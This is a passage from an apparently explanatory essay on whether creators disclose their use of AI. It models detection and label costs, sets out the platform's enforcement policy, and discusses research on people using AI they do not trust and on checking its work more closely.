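If a label costs 20% of earnings and getting caught costs 50%, creators should disclose when the chance of detection is above 40%. The two thresholds affect different terms in this inequality. If viewers become indifferent to AI, *f* falls to zero and creators lose no earnings by disclosing. If AI work becomes harder for the platform's software to recognise, β falls and more creators hide their use of AI.

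In the full model, the platform should require disclosure only when AI's quality and cost savings are both intermediate. As AI improves, the platform's best policy moves from strict deterrence to catching some offenders, and eventually to giving up enforcement. Mandatory disclosure leaves creators as a group worse off even when the platform gains. These conclusions assume that viewers keep discounting labelled work. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that the discount could shrink as AI becomes familiar, though Schilke and Reimann found that even frequent users of AI trusted people less for admitting they used it.

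### Using what one distrusts

Low trust doesn't always stop people from using AI. *Social Media Clones* (2025) mentions research on a "Trust Paradox", in which people are much more willing to use AI than their trust in it would suggest. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* cites a 2025 survey in which only 32% of Americans trusted AI, while Nahar and colleagues cite an estimate that 53% of the population adopted AI within three years. If both figures described the same people, at least a fifth of them would be using AI without trusting it, but the figures come from different sources and may not cover the same population.

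People can also say they trust AI work less and then act much as they would have anyway. Wang and colleagues' readers thought the labelled article was less accurate, but it left them with the same opinion of the policy. Abel and Johnson's readers rated a story lower when they thought ChatGPT had written it, but offered just as much to finish reading it. A story can't do its reader much harm, so enjoying one requires very little trust. Someone who reads through a chatbot's draft of a letter before sending it isn't taking much risk either.

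When the stakes are higher, people may keep using the work but check it more. Schilke and Reimann point out that when trust falls, people share less information and monitor each other more. A client who learns that a designer uses AI might stay but start asking to see every draft. That client would look satisfied in the sales figures, although the time spent checking could cancel out much of what the AI saved.
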